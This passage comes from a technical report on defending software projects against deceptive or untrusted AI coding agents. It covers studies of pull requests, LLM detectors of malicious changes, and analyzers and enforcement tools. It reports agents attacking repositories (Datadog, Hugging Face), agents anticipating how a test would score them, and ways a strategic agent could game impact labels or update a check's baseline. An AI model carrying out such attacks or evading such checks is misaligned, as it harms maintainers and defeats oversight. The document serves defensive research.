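In another case, an agent attacked projects through their public contribution systems. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarizes a report by the monitoring and security company Datadog, a self-described AI agent opened 16 pull requests in nine repositories over four days and attacked two of Datadog's repositories. Its operator may have told it to do so, so the case is evidence of what agents can do rather than of disobedience.

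### What agents' pull requests normally look like

To recognize concealment, a reviewer would need to know what agents' honest changes look like. Several studies from 2026 help with this, all using AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Nobody has checked the collection for deliberate deception, but nothing in the studies suggests that it is common there.

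Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined how well descriptions match the code in 23,247 pull requests. Their score is based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions were edited, and whether its wording fits the type of task. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a clear mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

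The researchers compared the score with their own judgement of 600 pull requests. About 74% of the mismatches the score flagged were real, and it found 55% of the real ones, so the 1.7% is only a rough estimate. The score also doesn't analyze what the code does, so it could miss a description that names the right files but leaves out an important effect.

Among 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, which is also what a deceptive author would do. An understated description is therefore a good reason to read the code more carefully, but weak evidence of intent to deceive.

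Projects merged only 115 (28.3%) of the pull requests with a clear mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the others. Many of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for labels that mark work in progress. The 71.7% that weren't merged therefore can't all be counted as misleading descriptions that reviewers caught.

Two other studies compare agents with people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) covers the size of their code changes and the quality of their descriptions of those changes. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) covers which outside packages they added, removed or updated.

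| Measure | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed (median) | 3 | 4 | Pham and Ghaleb |
| Directories changed (median) | 1 | 2 | Pham and Ghaleb |
| Lines changed (median) | 90 | 88 | Pham and Ghaleb |
| Similarity between commit messages and code (median) | 0.72 | 0.68 | Pham and Ghaleb |
| Similarity between the overall description and commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 | Pham and Ghaleb |
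| Added or updated packages with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% | Singla and colleagues |

Agents' changes usually touch only a few files in one directory, so a small change by an agent is not suspicious in itself. The differences in description quality are small. Pham and Ghaleb compared messages with code by having a language model write a message for each change and measuring how similar the real message was. Agents may have scored higher partly because language models write in similar ways.

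Agents also change dependencies routinely. Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent pull requests, an average of about 1.6 per pull request, compared with about 9.6 for people. These averages don't show what share of pull requests change dependencies, because a single pull request can change hundreds. Of the agents' changes, 45% were additions, 29.5% were removals and 25.5% were version updates.

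The axios attack showed why a tool might treat every new dependency as high-risk. In this collection, that rule would have flagged about 24,000 additions by agents, but fewer pull requests, because a single pull request can add several packages. When agents chose a version with a known vulnerability, a safe version was available 86.58% of the time. Carelessness could explain these choices, but deliberate choices of vulnerable versions would look much the same.

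Many of these changes attract little visible scrutiny. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that 5,015 of 7,191 agent pull requests to popular Python projects (69.8%) drew no comments. Most of those 5,015 came from Codex, and projects merged 95.7% of the closed Codex ones. Someone may still have read the code without commenting, as often happened at Vercel. A security scanner found no net change in the number of weaknesses for 98.53% of the closed pull requests without comments, but that group would also include changes with flaws the scanner couldn't detect.

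Agents do not seem to cause more accidental defects than people do. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. This is a good reason to use agents, but it provides little evidence about deliberate flaws.

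The studies share a data source, so they don't independently confirm one another. Most of the agents' pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's study date from the first half of 2025, and newer models may describe their work more accurately. A detector based on the behavior of older agents could quickly become outdated.

### How well language models spot malicious changes

The most detailed figures on detection in daily use come from Datadog. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe a reviewer called BewAIre that reads the edited lines of each pull request and information such as its author and repository type. It labels each change malicious or benign and alerts security engineers to those it labels malicious.

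On a test set of several hundred pull requests, BewAIre's accuracy was above 99.3%. Most of the set was benign, so a tool that approved everything would also have scored well. Datadog therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of benign changes cleared. It was above 93.5%. Even if BewAIre cleared every benign change, it must have caught at least 2 × 93.5% − 100% = 87% of the malicious ones.

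Datadog puts BewAIre's false alarm rate at 0.03%, down from more than 10% in early prototypes. The company gets nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so that would cut false alarms from about 1,000 a week to three. If one pull request in 10,000 is malicious and BewAIre catches 87% of those, there would be about 0.87 true alarms a week. A security team could investigate every alarm, and between a fifth and a quarter of them would be real.

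The false alarm rate can't have come from the test set alone, since one false alarm among a few hundred pull requests would put the rate above 0.03%. It probably reflects the months in which Datadog's security teams checked each alert by hand. They also used false alarms and new attacks to improve the tool, so it may do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The share of malicious changes it catches in daily use is unknown, because nobody has a list of the ones it missed.

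BewAIre has caught real attacks. Datadog says these included the "Hackerbot" campaign, and sysdesign-wiki reports that it detected both of the AI agent's attacks on the company. But the examples Lamb and colleagues describe contained code that stole passwords or access tokens, which has few innocent explanations. A flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, such as those in the Linux patches, gives a reviewer much less evidence. In a separate test, *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that six AI reviewers on smaller or older models caught 42% to 79% of 208 malicious changes. The reviewers saw each change whole, and the paper reports no false alarm rate for this test.

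Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms when real attacks are rare. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a scan of about 120,000 repositories that flagged 1,553 as potentially malicious. Manual review found that 502 were false alarms, almost a third of those flagged but only about 0.4% of those scanned. Most of the false alarms were legitimate tools, such as remote administration programs, that behave much like malware. The scan covered whole repositories, so its rates don't apply directly to single changes.

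METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the attack on Hugging Face, and the model's account of the malicious draft pull request did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Asked for a second review, another AI analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the pull request. METR saw no specific evidence that either analyst was deliberately misleading it. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attacking agents, so a team that uses the same model to write and review code shouldn't treat the review as independent.

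### What differs from a human attacker

The XZ attacker spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust, and the Linux experiment tested only three flawed patches. Agents work on a much larger scale. The full AIDev collection has more than 456,000 pull requests from 61,000 repositories, according to Hasan and colleagues. A harmful tendency in a tiny share of an agent's changes could affect many projects, and reviewers would have less time for each change.

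More attempts also give the defender more chances to catch one. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of catching each malicious change, independently of the others. After ten such changes, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having caught at least one. But on average, eight of the ten would get through, so the operator would need to recheck the agent's earlier work after the first detection. If the agent repeated one trick that the reviewer couldn't recognize, the attempts would not be independent and the reviewer might miss them all.

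A person can study a public analyzer too, but an agent can do so quickly and on every task. In the ExploitGym test, agents read the published paper about the test to work out how OpenAI would score them. They got an important detail wrong, because OpenAI never checked the transcripts the way they expected. An agent may therefore be able to use public information to anticipate a check without learning exactly which checks a company runs.

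The threat of being caught may also affect AI agents differently than it affects people. Wheeler argued that imperfect checks can deter people who fear exposure. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. At least one other agent abandoned a risky plan after weighing the danger to its own task. These cases suggest that agents can respond to risk, but that the risk of failing a single task may not always stop them.

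The operator's biggest advantage is being able to inspect the agent that wrote the change. Investigators still don't know who planted the XZ backdoor or what that person was thinking. METR, by contrast, could read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The operator can also give an agent the same task again, perhaps without the impact tool, and see whether it writes the change differently.

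These advantages were limited in practice. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use AI systems for most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. METR also couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while its agents were carrying it out.

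## What would make an impact estimate usable as security evidence?

An impact tool's "small" label is evidence that a change is harmless only if harmful changes get that label less often than harmless ones do. Whether they do depends on who wrote the change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful, and the tool labels 60% of harmless changes small and the other 40% large.

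### How much a "small" verdict is worth

Careless authors do nothing to influence the label. Assume that their harmful changes are mostly in code that much else depends on, so the tool labels only 10% of them small. Strategic authors want the small label, and assume that they get it 95% of the time. A million changes would then include 1,000 harmful ones, with these labels:

| Label | Harmless changes | Harmful changes, if all their authors are careless | Harmful changes, if all their authors are strategic |
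|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 599,400 | 100 | 950 |
| Large | 399,600 | 900 | 50 |

With careless authors, 100 of the 599,500 small changes are harmful, or about 1 in 6,000, which is about a sixth of the original rate of 1 in 1,000. With strategic authors, 950 of the 600,350 small changes are harmful, or about 1 in 630. A team that skips review for small changes would then leave the riskier group unreviewed.

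If the tool labels a share q of harmful changes and a share p of harmless ones small, the label multiplies the odds of harm by q/p. This factor is 0.10/0.60, or one sixth, for careless authors and 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, for strategic ones. A real project might have both. If each group wrote half of the harmful changes, about 1 in 1,140 small changes would be harmful, slightly better than with no label. But strategic authors would have written 475 of every 525 harmful changes labelled small, so the label would mostly filter out accidents.

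A "large" verdict is still useful evidence about reach, because the tool gives it after finding chains of dependencies that a reviewer can check, and an author can't create such a chain by hiding one. Some of the chains may be false, but they waste reviewers' time rather than weaken security. The verdict isn't evidence of bad intent. In the table, strategic authors avoid it so well that only about 1 in 8,000 large changes is harmful. A large change deserves review because any flaw in it could affect a lot of code, whoever wrote it.

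A team could therefore review changes with large estimates more closely without reviewing those with small estimates any less. This is safe but gives up most of the time savings that made the estimates attractive. To justify skipping review, a remedy has to lower q for strategic authors without lowering p so much that people end up reading nearly everything.

### Treating unresolved calls as far-reaching

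The most direct remedy is for the analyzer to fail closed, assuming the worst whenever it can't work something out. *Defensive Points-To Analysis* (Smaragdakis and Kastrinis, 2018) takes this approach for Java. A points-to analysis works out which objects a variable may hold, and so which functions a call on that variable may run. Reflection alone puts about 80% of the 461 Java programs in one earlier collection outside the usual soundness proofs.

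Their analysis accepts almost any program but guarantees its answers only for the parts it can verify. It starts by assuming every variable could hold anything, and lists a variable's possible objects only if it can follow the value from its last assignment and rule out interference by code it can't analyze. The guarantee still depends on a few assumptions, such as that no code corrupts the program's memory. An unresolved variable keeps an empty list, which means it could hold anything, so an impact tool would be wrong to read the empty list as "no calls".

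Guaranteeing answers reduces coverage. On large Java programs, the analysis gave guaranteed answers for 34% to 74% of the local variables that a conventional, unsound analysis covers. That is impressive given such pessimistic assumptions, but it leaves many calls unresolved.

Unresolved calls can greatly enlarge an impact estimate. If such a call could run any function, it could run the one someone just edited. Let U be the set of functions that contain unresolved calls. Applying Tiwari and colleagues' formula to functions, the estimate for a change Δ becomes BR(Δ) ∪ BR(U), where BR(U) is U and everything that depends on it. If 20 functions in a program of 1,000 contain unresolved calls, and another 280 depend on those 20, every estimate covers at least 300 functions, even when the change only corrects a typo in an error message.

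Failing closed may still be worthwhile. With the invented numbers, if it cuts the share of changes labelled small from 60% to 30% for harmless changes and from 95% to 5% for strategic authors' changes, the risk among changes labelled small is again about 1 in 6,000. But people have to read about 70% of all changes instead of 40%.

It takes less work to leave the graph alone and report where it is incomplete. Rafieian and colleagues did this with CGRizz, whose warnings covered most of the missed edges in unfamiliar programs. A merge gate could refuse automatic approval whenever a warning concerns code that might call the edited function. It should check beyond the edited lines, because in asciinema the missing edge was often several calls away. Warnings can't cover a gap that nobody has diagnosed, and the change's author can look for those gaps too.

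### Declaring dynamic calls in advance

An analyzer needs fewer assumptions if programmers declare in advance what their dynamic calls may reach. GraalVM Native Image, which compiles Java programs into standalone executables, already requires this. Oracle's *GraalVM, Reflection and Native Image* defines the tool's closed-world assumption as the rule that all the code a program can call must be known at build time. The tool leaves out code that its analysis finds unreachable, so a missed call would break the program.

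GraalVM's *Reachability Metadata* explains how this works for reflection. If the class name is a constant, the compiler looks up the class during the build. It treats some variables that never change as constants, so it could probably resolve the example that OPAL couldn't, where a variable held the text "Target". For other names, developers list the classes and functions that the program may look up, usually in a settings file. In a strict mode that GraalVM plans to make the default, looking up an unlisted class or function causes an error while the program runs.

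In the earlier example, function c runs whichever function a settings file names. If c did this through reflection, it could run f only if the developers had declared f. An impact tool could then assume that c may call any declared function, rather than any function in the program. The tool would overstate c's reach, but it would no longer miss the call to f. It also would not automatically count c as affected by an edit to an undeclared function.

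Developers have to write and maintain these declarations. Tests can reveal a missing declaration because it causes an error, but a rarely used feature may fail only after release. A program can also catch the error by accident and continue running, so GraalVM has a setting that stops the program immediately.

Declarations can also be too broad. One line can allow reflective access to every function in a class, which saves effort but gives the analyzer less information. GraalVM can't determine in advance what native code will look up, so developers have to declare that as well. A program may also choose a class during the build by reading its name from a file, so an edit to that file can change the finished program even though no source code or declaration has changed.

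Java is slowly moving in a similar direction. *JEP draft* (Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold, 2023) describes a policy called "integrity by default", using the example of a counter whose value should always be even. The value is stored in a private field, which normally only the counter's own class can change, so a reader can check the rule by reading that class. But some forms of reflection and native code can change private fields from outside the class, and the reader would then have to check the whole program, including anything it loads while running.

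Under the new policy, only the developer of the whole application, not a library, can permit the use of such features, through options set when the program starts. Trying to use them without permission causes an error, so an analyzer can rule out many hidden effects without having to find them. But the policy is designed to control libraries, and a coding agent may be working on the application itself. Inside Java Newscast's *Java 26 Warns of Deep Reflection* notes that developers can store one of these options in an argument file or in the program's manifest. An agent may be able to edit both.

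### Building from known inputs

None of this helps if the build adds code that the analyzer never saw. An isolated build runs in a fresh environment that contains only the declared files and tools, usually without network access. If a build script needs an undeclared file, the build fails. The analyzer can then use the same list of inputs as the build.

Switching to isolated builds could take a lot of work. Sotiropoulos and colleagues found undeclared dependencies in 83% of the Make projects they tested, and isolation would turn many of these into build failures that someone has to fix. Isolation also doesn't make a build script harmless, because if an agent edits a script that the project declares, the isolated build will run the edited version. A sensible impact rule would treat such an edit as affecting everything the script helps to build.

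A reproducible build gives the same output whenever someone repeats it with the same source, tools and settings. Several people can build the program separately and compare the results, so an attacker who tampers with one build machine will cause a mismatch. Making a build reproducible takes work, because the output often includes harmless details that vary between builds, such as the time or a folder name.

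Reproducibility shows which inputs produced a program, but not whether those inputs are safe. Two people who built XZ Utils from the same malicious tarball, on the kind of system it targeted, could have got identical copies of the backdoor. Comparing their build with one from the repository would have been more useful, since the activating code was only in the tarball. Even then, harmless differences between the two sets of build files might have caused mismatches that people learned to ignore.

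The analyzer also has to examine the version that users will run. Google's *Caveats*, a page about its analysis tool Capslock, says the tool should read the same source code as the build. Go lets developers include a file only for certain operating systems, and Capslock analyzes one such configuration at a time, so a team that releases its program for Linux and Windows would need to analyze both versions. This multiplies the computing time but is easy to automate.

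### What the changed code is able to do

Even a perfect estimate of which functions depend on a change doesn't show what the change does. Capslock addresses part of this gap by searching in the other direction. It follows calls forward from a piece of Go code to standard library functions with "capabilities", meaning the ability to perform privileged operations such as opening files, using the network or starting other programs.

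Google's Capslock tool reports the code it can't follow. It lists native code, unsafe memory access and the execution of external programs as separate capabilities, and does the same for reflection unless it can establish that a particular use adds no new capabilities. It labels calls "unanalyzed" if it couldn't trace them because of its own limitations. A reader can therefore distinguish a package in which Capslock found nothing from one it couldn't fully examine.

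Comparing two versions of code is probably more useful than listing all its capabilities. Google's *capslock* (2025) includes a command that lists the capabilities added between two revisions. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of updates to Go packages add a capability. These updates are rare enough that a person could review each one.

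Suppose that 2% of harmless updates and half of harmful ones add a capability. The second figure is invented. A new capability then multiplies the odds of harm by 0.50/0.02, or 25, while the absence of one only halves them. If strategic authors avoid new capabilities 95% of the time, the absence of one multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.98, so it provides almost no evidence of safety. It also can't mislead much, because nearly all harmless updates add no capability either.

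The comparison also depends on how finely the tool divides the code. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* shows the output for a project with about 45 packages, which together can already use files and the network, start other programs and run arbitrary code. If an agent added a network connection, a project-wide list would show no new kind of capability. A comparison by package or by function would be more sensitive but raise more alarms.

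Google acknowledges Capslock's remaining limits. The tool may report a capability that the program never uses, because the relevant branch never runs. More seriously, it doesn't warn about some data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once, though these can make a Go program do almost anything. It also can't tell whether code does its job correctly. For example, Åkesson's program could accept a fake warhead without any new capability. Google concludes that important software still requires some trust in its authors, a condition that an untrusted coding agent doesn't meet.

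### From predicting reach to limiting it

Impact estimates and capability reports both predict what a program could do, but the program still runs if the prediction is wrong. An enforcement mechanism blocks forbidden actions while the program runs, so a hidden call may still happen but can't carry them out. Mistakes also become easier to notice, because a policy that is too strict breaks a legitimate program.

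*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) limits what the packages in a JavaScript server program can do at runtime. It uses a list that specifies, for each package, which packages it may load and which of seven capabilities it may use. It then runs each file in an environment that permits only what the list allows.

One example is rate-map, a small package for converting numbers. A malicious version loaded a different package while it ran and altered that package's code. It disguised the other package's name, which makes the connection hard to find by reading the source. NodeShield checks each attempt to load a package when it happens, so it doesn't need to find the connection in advance. It would have blocked this attempt because the list didn't include the package, and it would also have blocked the new access to the file system.

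This makes a coarse impact estimate more reliable. If the system blocks every undeclared load, the declared list contains every package that another may load directly, however the code computes the name. A backward walk over the list could then miss fewer connections, but it could still miss some because packages can influence each other through shared objects, which NodeShield deliberately leaves unprotected. Native code and separately started programs can also bypass NodeShield's checks, so it treats permission to use each of them as a capability.

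In tests on 67 samples of known malware, NodeShield could have prevented 66 of the attacks, while an older tool could have prevented 56. NodeShield added less than a millisecond to each request. The attack it missed was in the package node-ipc, whose previous, harmless version already had permission to use files and the network. The result for new malicious packages assumes that a developer reviews the requested capabilities and refuses suspicious ones. Only five of the packages attacked during installation, out of nearly 1,600 that the researchers had collected. They recommend other tools for such attacks.

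The review effort seems manageable. Across six server projects, developers would have had to review fewer than one capability per dependency update on average, and between 0 and 13 for a new dependency. But NodeShield's threat model covers untrusted packages but not an untrusted application author. An agent that edits the application's own code can use every permission the application already has. To limit such an agent, a team would need to split the application into parts with separate permissions.

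*Eventually Sound Points-To Analysis with Missing Code* (Bastani, Clapp and colleagues, 2017) combines prediction with checks at run time. Its analysis of Android apps starts with optimistic assumptions about missing code, then adds checks to the app that report when an assumption proves false. The analysis uses these reports to correct itself, and after a finite number of corrections it is sound for the available code. The checks slowed real apps only slightly. Until the last correction, however, the analysis can still be wrong, and if a check only sends a report, the harmful call may already have happened. For security, the program would have to stop as soon as a check fails.

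Enforcement also fails if developers don't use it. Java's built-in permission system, the Security Manager, could stop code from using files or the network. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) proposed disabling it permanently because it took a lot of work to maintain and developers had rarely used it on servers. Inside Java (2024) adds that many developers found its permissions cumbersome. NodeShield seems designed to avoid this kind of problem, since it has only seven capabilities and drafts the initial list itself. The draft comes from a simple text search, though, so it can miss capabilities or grant unnecessary ones.

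### Keeping the analyzer out of the author's control

All these measures depend on settings, and an author who can change the settings can weaken the check without hiding anything in the code. For example, git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) uses Capslock to stop a build when the code gains a new capability. It compares the code with a baseline, a saved list of approved capabilities that developers keep in the same repository. Keeping the list there gives it a history and lets reviewers see when it changes. But if an agent can update the baseline without approval in the same change that adds a capability, the check will pass.

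GraalVM's declarations, Java's start-up options and npm's list of approved install scripts have the same weakness. Pressler and colleagues suggest a good general principle, that "the integrity of components is best enforced by the infrastructure that provides them". They apply it to Java, which relies on the operating system to protect its files. The equivalent for an impact tool is to run the analyzer on a system the agent can't write to. That system should take the settings and baseline from the last approved version of the project, not from the proposed change, and send the result straight to the merge gate.

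The separation has to cover everything that can alter the verdict, including the analyzer's version, its list of excluded folders, the build configuration it examines and the threshold for "small". Someone who didn't assign or write the change should approve edits to any of these. That will slow some legitimate work, since a new feature may need a new capability, but the 2% figure for Go packages suggests that such requests could be rare.

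Write protection ensures that the verdict comes from the analyzer the team chose, and without that assurance, improvements to the analysis are of little use. It doesn't fix the analyzer's blind spots, which an agent can still look for by running its own copy if the analyzer is public. Keeping the settings secret would have the same weakness as Wheeler's secret checks.

### Would strict rules flag too much ordinary code?

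The main practical objection to these remedies is that ordinary programs often break strict rules. Most of the 461 Java programs mentioned above use reflection, which soundy analyzers cover only partly for this reason. Shi and colleagues found that even a method combining static analysis with information from test runs could take 91.2% of the time needed to run every test. If a gate labels nearly every change large or unknown, reviewers will ignore it or ask for exemptions.

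A developer on an OpenJDK (2023) mailing list raised the same worry, asking whether Java's new restrictions would still be worthwhile if every real application needed exemptions. The developer suspected they would be, because the inconvenience would push library authors to stop using the restricted features. Java's maintainers are applying that pressure gradually. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 500*, Java will at first only warn when reflection changes a field whose value is supposed to be permanent, and will later block the change unless the application allows it. This gradual approach is reasonable for human programmers with decades of existing code, but it takes years.

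Coding agents may not need so much time. A company can require its agents to write in a restricted style from the start, and an agent can readily rewrite rejected code at little expense. In the CGRizz study, the coding agent removed 30 of 47 missed edges from existing programs.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, tested a much stricter version of this idea. In their system, TACIT, an agent acts by writing short programs in a restricted form of Scala, which forbids reflection and other features that could hide what code does. To access files or the network, a program must hold a value called a capability. The compiler tracks which capabilities each function can use and rejects code that would exceed its permissions. A function that holds none can do a calculation but can't send the result anywhere. The researchers assume that the model may be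 working for an attacker, and trust only the compiler, the library that provides the capabilities, the system that runs the code and an optional local model.

Two models each attempted 131 tasks involving a folder of secrets, and many of the tasks included hidden instructions or direct requests to leak them. With the type protection, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets safe in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them directly or by deception.

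The restrictions had little effect on performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. On simulated customer-service tasks, all three models tested scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. The compiler rejected few programs in those tasks, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two attempts.

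This is good evidence that agents can work under strict rules, but it doesn't show that they can write every change in an analyzable form. In the SWE-bench test, TACIT checked the short programs the agent used to read files, edit them and run commands. It did not check the resulting patch, which could still contain reflection or a deliberate flaw. *LACUNA* (2026) comes closer to what an impact estimate needs. It lets a model fill a gap in a program with new code, which the compiler checks under the same rules as the rest of the program. The new code can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program, so the team can limit what the code can do before the agent writes it.

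A ban on reflection would also make its use more informative. Reflection is too common in ordinary code to be a useful warning sign, but an honest agent clearly told to avoid it should rarely use it. A check can reject any change that uses reflection, without anyone having to judge intent.

Most agents work on existing projects, however, and a rule for new code doesn't recover the edges already missed there. A project could apply the strict rules to agents first, and require declarations for the dynamic calls that people wrote earlier. Until it has those declarations, it should label the reach of many small-looking changes "unknown". Even in fully analyzable code, an agent could still do harm using only the permissions its task requires. Odersky and colleagues state that TACIT does not prevent incorrect results, leaks through timing, or anything done by outside programs that the agent has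 permission to run.
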